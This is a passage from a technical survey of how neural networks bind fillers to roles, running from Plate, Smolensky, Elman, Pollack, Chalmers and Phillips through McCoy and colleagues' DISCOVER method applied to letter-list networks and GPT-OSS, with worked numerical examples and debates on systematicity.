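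To recover x, the system convolves the result with a rearranged copy of c, in which the first number stays in place and the others appear in reverse order. Each number in the answer is the corresponding number in x times c₀² + c₁² + c₂², plus some unwanted products. When the vectors are random, these products are as likely to be negative as positive, so they tend to cancel, while the squares add up because they are never negative. Plate therefore requires the numbers in each vector to be random and independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/n, which makes the squares add up to about 1.

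By Plate's formula, the cancellation leaves noise in each recovered number about as large as the number itself. The recovered vector is still much more similar to the right item than to unrelated ones, because similarity combines evidence from hundreds of numbers. A convolution code is therefore good enough for recognising an item but not for reconstructing it. Plate adds a clean-up memory, which stores every item the system might have to produce and replaces a noisy vector with the nearest stored one.

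In a simulation with 512 numbers per vector, Plate encoded "Mark ate the fish" as the sum of a vector for eating, Mark bound to the eater role, and the fish bound to the eaten role. Unbinding the eater role gave a vector with a similarity of 0.62 to Mark, 0.47 to John and 0.41 to Paul. John and Paul scored fairly high because all the vectors for people share features, but the clean-up memory would return Mark.

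Unbinding gives a less certain answer when the item is inside an embedded sentence. In the code for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", unbinding the eater in a single step gave Mark a score of 0.27, barely ahead of Paul with 0.23. Recovering the embedded sentence first, cleaning it up, and then unbinding the eater brings the score back to 0.62. But this only works if the clean-up memory already contains the embedded sentence. If the sentence is new, the system has to store it first or use the noisier single-step method.

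Convolution also gives the same result in either order, so the agent of an object gets the same code as the object of an agent. Giving each verb its own roles, such as "eater" instead of "agent", prevents most of these confusions, but they can return when a sentence contains another sentence with the same verb. Plate describes variants of convolution that preserve order by rearranging the two inputs differently before combining them.

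### One formula for many schemes

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a more general form of Smolensky's code, the linearly transformed tensor product:

code = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here W is a fixed matrix of weights and b is a constant vector. W can stretch, rotate or compress the original code, so the result may not look like a grid of products. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks learn codes of this form during training, without anyone designing them. This hypothesis has to be tested by experiment.

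Plate's code has this form. Each number in a circular convolution is a sum of particular entries of the tensor product, so W consists of zeros and ones and b is zero. Some other schemes bind by multiplying filler and role unit by unit, which keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product. Others multiply the filler by a separate matrix for each role. W can do this too if the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), by applying one matrix to the first column of the tensor product and another to the second, and adding the results.

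W can reproduce any scheme that multiplies filler numbers by role numbers, computes each bound pair as weighted sums of those products, and adds the pairs together. This does not cover schemes that put the products through a threshold.

A code in this family can still lose its bindings. If the matrices for subject and object are identical, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. The family also includes codes with an unrelated vector for each combination of filler and role, because W can map each unit of a conjunctive code to its own vector. A good fit is therefore stronger evidence of how a network combines fillers and roles when the fit extends to combinations that were not used to find W and the vectors.

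### Whether absent parts can cause anything

Smolensky offered the tensor product as a structured but non-Classical code. In their reply, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin deny that it has the right kind of structure. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes their requirement that a Classical constituent be present whenever the whole expression is. "A" meets this requirement because it is on the tape whenever "A&B" is. But a network's binding units can hold the matrix for "cats chase dogs" without the vector (1, 2) being active anywhere.

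Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the parts cannot affect how the network processes the whole, because absent parts cannot cause anything. On their view, the matrix may represent a structure without having one. Their other objection is that networks allow systematicity but do not guarantee it.

The worked example offers a test of the claim about causes. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" has rows (3, −1) and (2, 1). Multiplying it by the matrix with rows (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96) gives rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4), which is the code for "dogs chase cats". The multiplying matrix swaps the subject and object roles and doesn't depend on which animals fill them, so it reverses any such sentence. The calculation is sensitive to structure but never extracts the code for either animal, so processing a code need not involve unpacking it first, contrary to what Lormand suspected.

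Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, gives a more direct answer. The vectors for the parts cause the whole code to have certain mathematical regularities, and those regularities cause the network to behave systematically. Because causation is transitive, the vectors are also a cause of the systematic behavior. This seems right for a network that begins with a vector for cats and then binds it, but is less clear for one that produces the matrix without ever activating that vector.

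Hadley argues that neither symbol systems nor neural networks are necessarily systematic. A symbol system is systematic only if it has algorithms that take expressions apart and recombine them, and those algorithms are no more inevitable than a particular set of weights in a network. Natural selection could have produced either. Smolensky had gone further in 1994, saying that the Classical theory obtains systematicity "by stipulation". Hadley thinks this underrates the Classical theory, which at least indicates what kind of algorithm would produce systematicity.

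Hadley's comparison is fair if the network already has the binding machinery. A network with multiplying units that can bind any filler to any role has everything it needs to represent "dogs chase cats" as soon as it can represent "cats chase dogs". The tensor product shows how a network could be systematic but doesn't explain why networks or brains would come to be built that way, so Fodor and McLaughlin can still ask why a mind should have that machinery.

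Aydede accepts more of the connectionist case. He argues that whether the parts of a code are physically present is a detail of implementation. In his view, a language of thought is defined by complex representations with a systematic structure and by processes that respond to that structure. A tensor product system that fully met both conditions would therefore be a new kind of language of thought, not the alternative to one that Smolensky wanted. In 1997 Aydede considered it an open question whether implicit structure could support all the processing this requires. Fodor argued in a follow-up the same year that Smolensky's solution still didn't work.

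### Binding by firing at the same time

Psychologists who want to explain how brains reason about relations make a separate criticism. In *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, Hummel and Heaton (2025) argue that binding must leave the codes for the role and the filler unchanged. The same neurons must represent the lion in "the lion is larger than the monkey" and in "the lion preys on the monkey", or the system would not capture what the two thoughts have in common.

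Conjunctive codes fail this requirement. The same objection applies to tensor products, because each binding unit responds jointly to a feature of the filler and a feature of the role. With the vectors used here, cats-as-subject is (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6) and cats-as-object is (0.8, −0.6, 1.6, −1.2). Their similarity is zero, so anything a later unit learned from the first pattern alone would not transfer to the second.

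Making the roles more alike would increase the transfer, but it would also increase the intrusion when the network unbinds with the role vectors themselves. A better reply to the objection is that unbinding returns the same vector, (1, 2), from either role, so later processing that works on the unbound vector will treat cats alike in both positions. The objection therefore applies much less to networks that unbind first than to networks that learn directly from the binding units.

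Hummel and Heaton favour a different solution, which Christoph von der Malsburg and a colleague proposed in the 1980s. Neurons that belong together fire at the same time, and neurons that don't belong together fire at different times. The neurons for lion, monkey, larger and smaller are all active in both of these thoughts, and only the timing differs:

| Moment | The lion is larger than the monkey | The monkey is larger than the lion |
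|---|---|---|
| 1 | lion, larger | monkey, larger |
| 2 | monkey, smaller | lion, smaller |

The pattern then repeats for as long as the thought lasts. No unit has to stand for a combination, and the system can create a new binding immediately by changing when the neurons fire.

The two approaches are mathematically similar. If we record the firing in a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment, the matrix is a sum of tensor products. Each product combines a firing pattern, lion-and-larger or monkey-and-smaller, with a vector that marks its moment. These time vectors keep the patterns separate, as the role vectors do in Smolensky's code. The practical difference is that a later stage receives one column at a time, with the code for each item intact.

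Synchrony also has a drawback, since its bindings last only while the neurons keep up their timing. Hummel and Heaton accept that the brain needs conjunctive codes to store bindings in long-term memory, but they hold that these codes are insufficient for symbolic thought.

They also think that synchrony is not enough. Researchers have observed synchronised firing in monkeys, cats and insects, none of which seems capable of fully symbolic thought. Hummel and Heaton argue that a symbolic mind must also group its bindings into relations with several places, and map one set of relations onto another. Grouping is needed as soon as a mind holds two comparisons at once. Suppose the lion is larger than the monkey and the house is larger than the car. Synchrony binds lion and house to "larger" and monkey and car to "smaller", but those four bindings are equally consistent with the lion being larger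 than the car. Adding the tensor product codes of two sentences causes the same confusion, and in both cases a further level of structure is needed to show which bindings belong together.

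## A whole sentence in one hidden vector: the networks of Elman and Pollack

Smolensky's codes for sentences come from a formula, so someone has to choose the roles in advance. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman and Jordan Pollack trained networks that learned their own codes for whole sentences. Both designs are recurrent, meaning the network's hidden code becomes part of a later input. The network uses the same weights at every step, so a fixed number of units can process sentences of different lengths.

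### Copying the hidden layer back

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a design called the simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time. After each word, the program copies the hidden activities into a set of context units. At the next step, the hidden layer receives both the new word and this copy:

new hidden code = f(W × word + U × previous hidden code)

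W and U are matrices of trained weights, and f is the function that each unit applies to its total. In a simplified version, W leaves the word's vector as it is, U halves the previous code, and there is no f. With the vectors used earlier, dogs = (2, 0, 1), chase = (0, 3, 1) and cats = (1, 1, 0), the hidden codes are:

| After | "dogs chase cats" | "cats chase dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| the first word | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
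| the second word | (1, 3, 1.5) | (0.5, 3.5, 1) |
| the third word | (1.5, 2.5, 0.75) | (2.25, 1.75, 1.5) |

The final codes differ because the vectors for earlier words have shrunk more. This is a tensor product code in which each role vector is a single number, 1 for the latest word, 0.5 for the one before it and 0.25 for the first. Three single numbers cannot be linearly independent, so exact unbinding isn't guaranteed. Elman's network had 70 hidden units and learned its weights, so training could determine what it kept and for how long.

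The network's task was to predict the next word. The text supplied the correct answers, so nobody had to label subjects or objects. Each word had its own input unit, so "boy" was no more similar to "boys" than to "sees" in the input.

The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with 23 vocabulary items. Verbs agree with their subjects, as in "John feeds dogs". "Chase" and "feed" need an object, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" can't. Any common noun can have a relative clause beginning with "who", and that clause can contain another. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb "sees" has to agree with "dog", although "boys" is closer.

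The network could not learn the task when it received the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. None of the sentences in the first phase had relative clauses, but 25% did in the second, 50% in the third, and 75% in the fourth.

### Agreement across a clause

The next word is usually uncertain, so Elman compared the network's outputs on new sentences with the actual probabilities of each possible next word. The error was 0.177, down from 12.45 before training. Giving every word the same activation would have produced an error of 1.92. The cosine between the predicted and actual probabilities, which is 1 when the two are in the same proportions, averaged 0.852.

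The harder test is a sentence such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". After "chases", Elman's network predicted a verb that agrees with "boys". A network that had learned only the pattern of simple sentences would have predicted an object, because "chases" requires one. Elman's network had already used "boys" one word earlier, when it predicted that a verb that takes an object would follow "Mary", since "boys" had to be the object of that verb.

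Elman reports no separate score for agreement across a clause. The evidence is a good average over all words, plus graphs for individual sentences that he describes as representative.

### Paths through the hidden layer

To find out how the network kept track of "boys", Elman recorded its hidden code after each word and applied principal component analysis. This method rotates the axes so that the first new axis follows the direction in which the codes vary most, the second follows the most remaining variation, and so on. A feature spread over many units may then show up along one axis.

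The second axis mainly recorded whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which was in the training data. The paths for the two sentences stayed apart on this axis throughout the relative clause and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered.

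Two other axes separated nouns by role. The code after "boy" differed slightly depending on whether "boy" was the subject or the object. Unlike the role-specific codes in Hinton's network, these two codes are patterns over the same 70 units and lie close together, so some of what the network learns about "boy" as a subject can carry over to "boy" as an object.

Embedding a clause shifted the path of the network's code. In "boy chases boy", the code moves from the subject region to the verb region to the object region. A relative clause follows roughly the same path, but shifted to one side and starting near the noun it modifies, and a clause inside that clause shifts the path again. The codes became unreliable after about three levels of embedding. This did the most harm where one clause interrupted another and the network had to return to an earlier subject. Elman considered such gradual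 limits an advantage, since people also struggle with sentences like "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away".

Elman did not change the hidden codes to see whether the predictions changed, so a distinction in the codes may not affect the predictions. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the hidden codes follow different paths through the two relative clauses, although the prediction task does not require telling the clauses apart. The evidence that the network uses the number axis is stronger, because the difference between singular and plural lasts exactly as long as the task requires it.

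In this network, every hidden vector for "boy" also reflects the words before it, so no vector stands for "boy" alone. Elman compares words to the numbers of a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and the open state reflects the whole sequence but doesn't physically contain the numbers. Elman uses van Gelder's term for this, functional compositionality. However, the numbers can't be recovered from a real lock's open state, and Elman's network never had to reproduce the words it had received.

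### Packing a tree into one vector

In *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, Pollack described a network that does have to restore the whole structure. It is called a recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, because it learns to reproduce its own input and applies the same operation repeatedly. Its compressor turns two vectors of k numbers into one vector of k numbers, and its reconstructor turns that vector back into the original two.

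For "the old dog slept on the mat", the compressor works from the bottom of the sentence's tree to the top:

1. old + dog → a
2. the + a → b
3. the + mat → c
4. on + c → d
5. slept + d → e
6. b + e → the code for the sentence

Every letter stands for a vector of the same length as the vector for a single word. At each step, the reconstructor outputs an estimate of the two inputs, and backpropagation adjusts both halves to reduce the error. The vector a is an output of step 1 and an input to step 2, so the training data for step 2 change whenever the weights do, and training has to settle on weights and codes together.

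To unpack the sentence, the reconstructor splits the sentence's code into approximations of b and e, then splits those, until only words remain. Training corrects each split separately, so small errors can build up over several levels. The system also needs a test for whether a vector is a word or a package to split further. *High-Capacity Recursive Neural Coding* lists problems with this test among the reasons the method never scaled up to practical applications.

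A network can fit two vectors into the space of one for a limited set of trees, because most pairs of vectors never occur. It can also store information in fine differences in activity. For example, alternating the digits of 0.25 and 0.81 gives 0.2851, and reading every second digit recovers both numbers. But the result has twice as many digits, and packing it with another number of the same length doubles them again. Pollack uses a binary version of this function to consider what such a memory could hold in the limit.

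In the first experiment, Pollack trained a network with k = 10 on seven small trees of word classes, such as determiner, noun and verb. The codes grouped by type of phrase, with one unit separating complete sentences from other phrases, although the training data did not label phrase types. The network could also represent 32 trees that it had not been trained on, which shows more than memorisation but falls far short of the unlimited range of sentences that linguists had in mind.

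Pollack then tested whether a network could use the codes. A larger memory had learned codes of 16 numbers for a set of sentences, including every sentence of the form "X loved Y" with X and Y chosen from John, Mary, Pat and man. A second network received the code for "X loved Y" and had to produce the code for "Y loved X". After training on 12 of the 16 sentences, it was right on the other four. The test was small, and four of the 16 sentences have the same person in both places, so they need no change.

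### From active to passive without unpacking

Chalmers carried out a larger test of the same idea. With five choices each for subject, verb and object, there were 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John". Chalmers used a memory that packs three vectors of 13 numbers into one. An active sentence takes one step. A passive sentence takes three, with an empty filler called "nil" where a phrase has only two words:

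1. is + loved + nil → a
2. by + John + nil → b
3. Michael + a + b → the code for the sentence

Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive version. He checked its answers by using the memory to unpack the output into words.

| Task | Training | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack and unpack sentences | all 250 sentences | the same sentences | 100% |
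| Active to passive | 75 pairs | the other 50 pairs | 100% |
| Passive to active | 75 pairs | the other 50 pairs | 100% |

Fodor and McLaughlin had argued that a code can support operations that depend on structure only if it contains its parts as separate pieces. One reply was that a network can extract the parts of Smolensky's and Pollack's codes, and that this is itself such an operation. Chalmers considers this reply correct but uninteresting, because if every operation had to begin by extracting the parts, the network would work like an ordinary symbol system that stores its symbols in an unusual way.

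The second network took the whole code for "John loves Michael" and produced the code for "Michael is loved by John" without reproducing the vector for John, loves or Michael on the way. It did more than memorise, because a lookup table for 75 sentences could not have transformed the other 50. The role-swapping matrix described earlier shows that such an operation is possible for tensor products, and Chalmers's network learned one for codes that nobody had designed.

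The second network's hidden layer may separate the two names before the output layer recombines them, and the accuracy figures can't rule this out. If a causal intervention on that layer could replace only John, the difference between operating on the whole and extracting the parts would be smaller than Chalmers suggests. Even so, the network never has to restore the words themselves, which is what the claim about extraction seemed to require.

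*Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* describes a network that learned to read all the words of a short sentence at once from its packed code. It got 81% of sentences entirely right when tested on new codes, and its mistakes were usually confusions of one noun with another or one verb with another. Chrisman (1991), in *Learning recursive distributed representations for holistic computation*, noted a drawback of Chalmers's method: the memory learns its codes without regard to the task they will later serve. Chrisman proposed an alternative and applied it to translation between English and Spanish.

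### How much the networks had already met

The 50 test sentences in Chalmers's experiment were new only to the second network, because the memory that encoded them had trained on all 250 sentences. When Chalmers trained the memory on a random sample instead, it had limited ability to encode and decode the remaining sentences. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to the vectors chosen for the words, and reports 100% generalisation on the original sentences with different vectors.

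The second network's training set almost certainly also contained every word in every position. Each name is the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences, and the chance that a random split would hold out all 25 for a given name is about one in a trillion. The perfect score is therefore evidence of what Hadley calls weak systematicity, but not of strong systematicity, which involves words in new positions.

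Hadley reached the same conclusion about six networks, including Elman's. Elman's network was trained on tens of thousands of sentences with only a handful of nouns, so each noun must have appeared many times as both subject and object. Elman acknowledged that the experiments tested generalisation only in a limited way. Chalmers used learning to show that a network able to form the passive can exist, and weak systematicity is enough for that. He did not offer his network as a model of learning, since people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form the passive.

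Composing learned transformations is still difficult for much larger networks. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) found that language models had limited success at this even after further training on sentence transformations.

### One name kept out of second place

Hadley's review left open whether the networks were incapable of strong systematicity or had never been tested for it. Phillips, in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?* (1998), tested Elman's design for it. The test used ordered pairs drawn from five names: Ann, Bill, John, Karen and Vivian. All five occurred in first position during training, but one name, such as Vivian, never occurred in second position. Each name had its own input unit and its own output unit.

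In the first task, the network read a pair one name at a time and then had to repeat it in order. With 200 training examples, drawn with repetition from the 20 permitted pairs, it made no errors on pairs with Vivian second. With 50 examples, it averaged 76% if the most active output unit counted as its answer, and 36% if every output also had to be on the right side of 0.5.

This is real generalisation to a new position, and it depends on the network's design. Both names use the same input units and the same output units, so the weights the network learns for Vivian in first position also work in second position. Phillips also examined the hidden codes after the network had read both names. Along some directions, all pairs with the same first name had practically the same value, whatever the second name was, so the network stored the first name independently of the second.

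In the second task, the network had to answer a question. It read a pair such as (John, Bill), followed by a signal that indicated whether to give the first or the second name. It trained on 40 of the 50 possible sequences. The other 10 had Vivian in second position, and in five of those the network had to give the second name, Vivian.

With 20 hidden units, the network learned all the training sequences in every run but never answered "Vivian" to these five questions. With 10 hidden units, it also answered none of them correctly. With eight, two of the ten runs got one of the five right, which is no better than chance, and neither of those runs had learned all the training sequences.

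Phillips explains the failure with a short argument. Suppose one hidden unit has to be active exactly when the answer is Vivian. The question adds q₁ to its total if it asks for the first name and q₂ if it asks for the second. The code for the pair adds v₁ if Vivian is first and v₂ if she is second. If t is the threshold, four conditions have to hold:

q₁ + v₁ > t  
q₂ + v₂ > t  
q₁ + v₂ < t  
q₂ + v₁ < t

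Adding the first two lines gives q₁ + q₂ + v₁ + v₂ > 2t, and adding the last two gives q₁ + q₂ + v₁ + v₂ < 2t, which is a contradiction. This is also why additive codes could not represent sameness. The network therefore needs at least two hidden units for Vivian, such as one that is active when she is first and the question asks for the first, and one that is active when she is second and the question asks for the second. If Vivian is never second in training, nothing trains the second unit to activate the output for Vivian.

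The argument shows that the training data don't determine the right weights. A network could still reach them from a lucky starting point, but Phillips reasonably requires success above chance. The argument also applies to Pollack's memory. That network has extra output units for restoring its previous code, but they aren't used to answer the question.

Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater had reported a more encouraging result for Elman's network in 1994. After "Mary says that John and boy", it correctly predicted a plural verb, though "boy" had never occurred in that position in training. Phillips replies that the network could make this prediction without having learned anything about "boy", because "and" already indicates that a noun will follow, and two nouns joined by "and" take a plural verb. In a companion experiment, the network predicted a noun after "Mary's", but neither of the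 two nouns that were new to that position.

Phillips suggests tensor products as one solution, because the result of unbinding appears on the same units whichever role is requested. Learning to name Vivian from one position therefore extends to the other. Adding multiplicative units to an ordinary network would not be enough, because if every pair of units can interact, the network has even more weights to learn separately and is less likely to generalise to a new position.

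### Similar words, mangoes and triangles

One could reply that Phillips made the test too hard by giving each name its own unit. If Vivian's vector resembled the vectors for the other four names, the weights trained on those would also work for hers. Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder used this approach in 1994. Their network transformed logical formulas, for example from "p implies q" to "not p, or q", and succeeded with a symbol, s, that had never occurred in training. The weights from the input unit specific to s were never trained, but all the symbols for propositions also shared an active unit, so the network had in effect already trained on part of s. Phillips notes that Chalmers's words also shared features with others of the same class.

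A network could acquire such similarities through earlier learning. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, grants that this may work in ordinary cases. Suppose a network has learned to name colours and has similar codes for them. If it then learns to answer "What colour is the chair?" after "John painted the chair red", it may also answer correctly when the chair is painted green or blue.

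But people can also answer the question after "John painted the chair mango", even if they know mango only as a fruit. English speakers who hear that John painted the chair "aka" will answer "aka" without knowing that it is Japanese for red. The network could have a similar code for "aka" only if it had already learned to treat such words as alike. Even if the code were based on the word's familiar letters, the network would need training on other unknown words in that position. People can tell from the context that the word is a colour, whatever its previous code.

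Phillips's strongest example involves three items, where A predicts B, B predicts C and C predicts A. Once people know that every problem has this form, they can infer the other two pairs from any one. If the shapes are a triangle, a square and a circle, and the triangle predicts the square, the square must predict the circle. A network that relied on similarities between shapes might answer "pentagon", because a pentagon has one more side than a square, just as a square has one more than a triangle. No fixed set of similarities can give the right answer in every problem, because what the square predicts depends on the third shape.

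Phillips assumes that people can do this and supports the assumption with a harder experiment by Graeme Halford and colleagues. Participants learned which meaningless string follows from another string and a shape. For example, "KEL" with a triangle might lead to "GOH". The four strings formed the corners of an imaginary square, and one shape meant a horizontal move and the other a vertical one. By the fourth set of new strings and shapes, every participant could predict the results of six of the eight combinations after seeing the other two.

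The argument assumes that the network's weights stay fixed while the network is tested. Mikael Bodén and Niklasson proposed a method that first adjusts the code for a new word to fit its context, then uses that code to draw an inference. Phillips shows that a network of this kind could solve the three-shape problem, though it isn't guaranteed to learn to. But its success would depend on weights that store the relation "A predicts B, B predicts C, C predicts A" separately from any particular shapes, and the shapes' original codes could be almost arbitrary. The argument is also weaker against a network with fixed weights that receives all three shapes and the first pair as input before it answers, since its activity can then record which shape comes third.

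## Letter lists to GPT-OSS: testing trained networks for role-filler structure

A trained network, like those of Elman and Pollack, could learn codes that fit Smolensky's formula without anyone building the formula in. Smolensky raised this possibility in 1990 but thought the learning methods of the time were too weak to do this for language. McCoy and colleagues tested it in 2026 on small networks that rearrange letters and on large language models. Their method, DISCOVER, replaces a network's hidden codes with codes from the formula and checks whether the network still gives the right answers.

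### Replacing half a network with a formula

Their first example is a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder, a recurrent network, reads the list and produces a hidden code of 64 numbers. Its decoder receives only this code and writes out the reversed list. The researchers trained ten copies from different random starts, and all ten reversed every test list correctly. The code must therefore record both the letters and their order.

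DISCOVER has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a hypothesis about the roles. For example, Q may fill the role "first", M the role "second" and Z the role "third".
2. They fit the linearly transformed tensor product to the encoder's codes. A training program adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant b until the formula's codes are as close as possible to the encoder's. The network itself does not change.
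3. They feed the formula's codes into the decoder in place of the encoder's codes, without training the decoder any further.
4. They count how many test lists the decoder still gets entirely right.

Unlike a probe, the formula has to supply everything the decoder needs, or the output will be wrong.

The researchers compared five hypotheses about roles:

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Possible roles |
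|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from the end | 6 |
| Two-way | one letter before it, two after it | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

With two-way positions, the decoder was right on at least 99.98% of the lists for every copy of the network. Positions counted from the end worked nearly as well, but positions counted from the start worked poorly. This fits the task, because the network has to output the last letter first, however long the list is. The bag of words also did badly, since it does not record order.

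### An equation the codes must obey

A formula with thousands of adjustable numbers might seem able to fit anything. But once the researchers have chosen the roles, it imposes strict conditions. With left-to-right roles, the codes must obey this equation:

code(QMZ) − code(QS) + code(VS) = code(VMZ)

To see why, let Q₁ be whatever Q contributes to the code when it is in first position, and so on for the other letters. Leaving out the constant b, the left side is

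(Q₁ + M₂ + Z₃) − (Q₁ + S₂) + (V₁ + S₂) = V₁ + M₂ + Z₃

which is the code for VMZ. The constant causes no trouble, because adding it, subtracting it and adding it again leaves one copy.

Under this hypothesis, the codes for three lists determine the code for a fourth. A non-linear network need not satisfy such an equation. It could represent Q differently at the start of a three-letter list than at the start of a two-letter list. Two-way roles allow for this, because Q has two letters after it in QMZ and only one in QS. The poor fit of left-to-right roles to the reversing network shows that the formula can fail even with a sensible hypothesis.

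The number of roles doesn't explain which hypotheses succeed either. The neighbour scheme has 729 roles and therefore many more adjustable numbers than the two-way scheme, but it fits worse. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles are equal in number but often differ greatly in how well they fit.

### Four kinds of network and three tasks

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on four kinds of network. The first was a recurrent network like the one above. The second was a multi-layer perceptron, which receives the whole list at once and passes it forward through its layers. The third was a transformer, which produces a separate code for each letter. Each code may have to hold only one letter, so they also built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder has access only to the code at the first position, which must therefore hold the whole list.

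Each kind of network learned to copy lists of up to six letters, reverse them, and interleave them by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. Ten random starts for each combination of task and kind of network gave 120 networks.

Two-way roles fitted all twelve combinations. The lowest average was 97.3%, for the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists, and the other eleven were above 99%. Left-to-right roles generally did better on copying and right-to-left roles on reversing. Neither was enough for most of the networks that interleaved, and the bag of words failed on all twelve combinations.

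The bag of words did much better on another task, sorting the letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't affect the answer. Two-way roles still fitted most kinds of network better, so some information about order remained. The formula fitted these networks less well overall, and the best scheme for the standard transformer reached only 87.1%.

The letter networks bear on Chalmers's question of whether networks of the right kind reliably become systematic under a range of conditions. These networks differed in design and random starting weights, and the same type of code fitted all of them. But the training lists were random, so every letter appeared in every position about equally often, which is much less true of words in real sentences.

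### A sentence packed into a full stop

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. It worked well on networks that copy lists of digits. But on four sentence encoders of the time, a bag of words did nearly as well as most role schemes that recorded order, so those encoders seemed to represent structure only weakly.

In the 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues analysed seven language models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. A language model has no single code for a sentence, so they used the code for the full stop, the first token at which the model has received the whole sentence. They trained separate decoders to reconstruct the sentence from this code alone. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were always right. For longer sentences with varied grammar, they usually reproduced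 more than half word for word.

The formula's codes worked perfectly for the short sentences when the roles were subject, verb and object. The longer sentences allowed a comparison between two hypotheses, that a word's role was its two-way position in the sentence or that it was its grammatical position, such as "adjective of the subject of the main clause".

Word order fitted considerably better than grammar. One possible reason was that the decoders had to write the words in order, so the researchers trained new ones to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead, but word order still fitted better. The full stop seems to store mainly a sequence of words, from which a decoder can derive the grammar.

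This experiment shows that the code contains the information and that a newly trained decoder can use it, but not that the language model itself does.

### Replacing every code for the input

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, by having the model itself read the formula's codes. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences from active to passive, from past tense to present, and from statements to questions.

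They fitted one formula for each of the model's 25 layers. They then replaced the codes of all input tokens in every layer, except those of instructions and examples that were the same in every prompt. The model had to produce its answer from the replacements.

The best hypothesis was that each token's code describes the token and everything before it, using roles specific to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", the code for "helped" would contain "the" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject noun, and "helped" as the verb. Each role also specifies which token's code it belongs to, so "spy" can contribute differently to the codes for "helped" and "poet".

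GPT-OSS performed almost as well with these roles as with its own codes on all six tasks. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Hypotheses in which each token's code describes only that token did worse, so the codes must combine several pieces of information.

The formula adds up a separate contribution from each token, so it cannot do the arithmetic itself, such as multiplying −6 by 3. But the task-specific roles contain some analysis of the input. In arithmetic, for example, a digit's role records whether the digit is negative and which operators came before it. The researchers' program assigns these roles, so the results do not show how GPT-OSS works out the structure of an expression.

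### Moving an adjective from object to subject

If a code is a sum of role-filler pairs, we should be able to change one pair without changing the others. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of causal intervention, which McCoy and colleagues call constituent surgery. To replace Z with U in the list Q M Z, they subtract the formula's vector for Z in third position from the network's code and add the vector for U in third position.

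With the vectors used earlier, "cats chase dogs" was the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (2, 1). To replace cats with otters = (2, 3), we subtract cats ⊗ subject and add otters ⊗ subject, which gives rows (3.6, −0.2) and (2.6, 1.8). All four numbers have changed, but unbinding the subject now returns (2, 3), the vector for otters, and unbinding the object still returns (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

In the letter networks, such edits worked almost every time. Editing GPT-OSS is harder because each word also leaves a trace in the codes of later tokens. To change "spy" to "astronaut", the researchers had to edit the codes of "spy" and every token after it, in every layer. They tested 31 kinds of edits on 100 examples each, and on average 90.3% produced the answer that the edited input should have had. The results they highlight include these:

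| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

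Most of these scores are above the overall average, so some of the other edits must have worked less well.

To move an adjective, the researchers keep the filler and change its role. For example, the input might be an instruction to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. They subtract "polite" as the object's adjective and add "polite" as the subject's adjective. GPT-OSS then responds as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving a relative clause can require a verb inside it to change from singular to plural, and the model usually made this change.

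When the researchers edited only the codes of the words they wanted to change, and not the traces in later tokens, replacing a filler worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much less well. This suggests that a word's identity is stored mostly in its own code, while its place in the structure is spread over the codes of many tokens.

### Word position or grammar?

Roles based on word order also fitted GPT-OSS quite well, especially in the language tasks. An edit that seems to move "polite" from object to subject might therefore only move it from one numbered position to another. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences like these:

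- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth position to eighth. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase describing the subject to the object, and in the second from the object to a phrase describing the object. If the codes record only word position, the edit made for one sentence should also work on the other.

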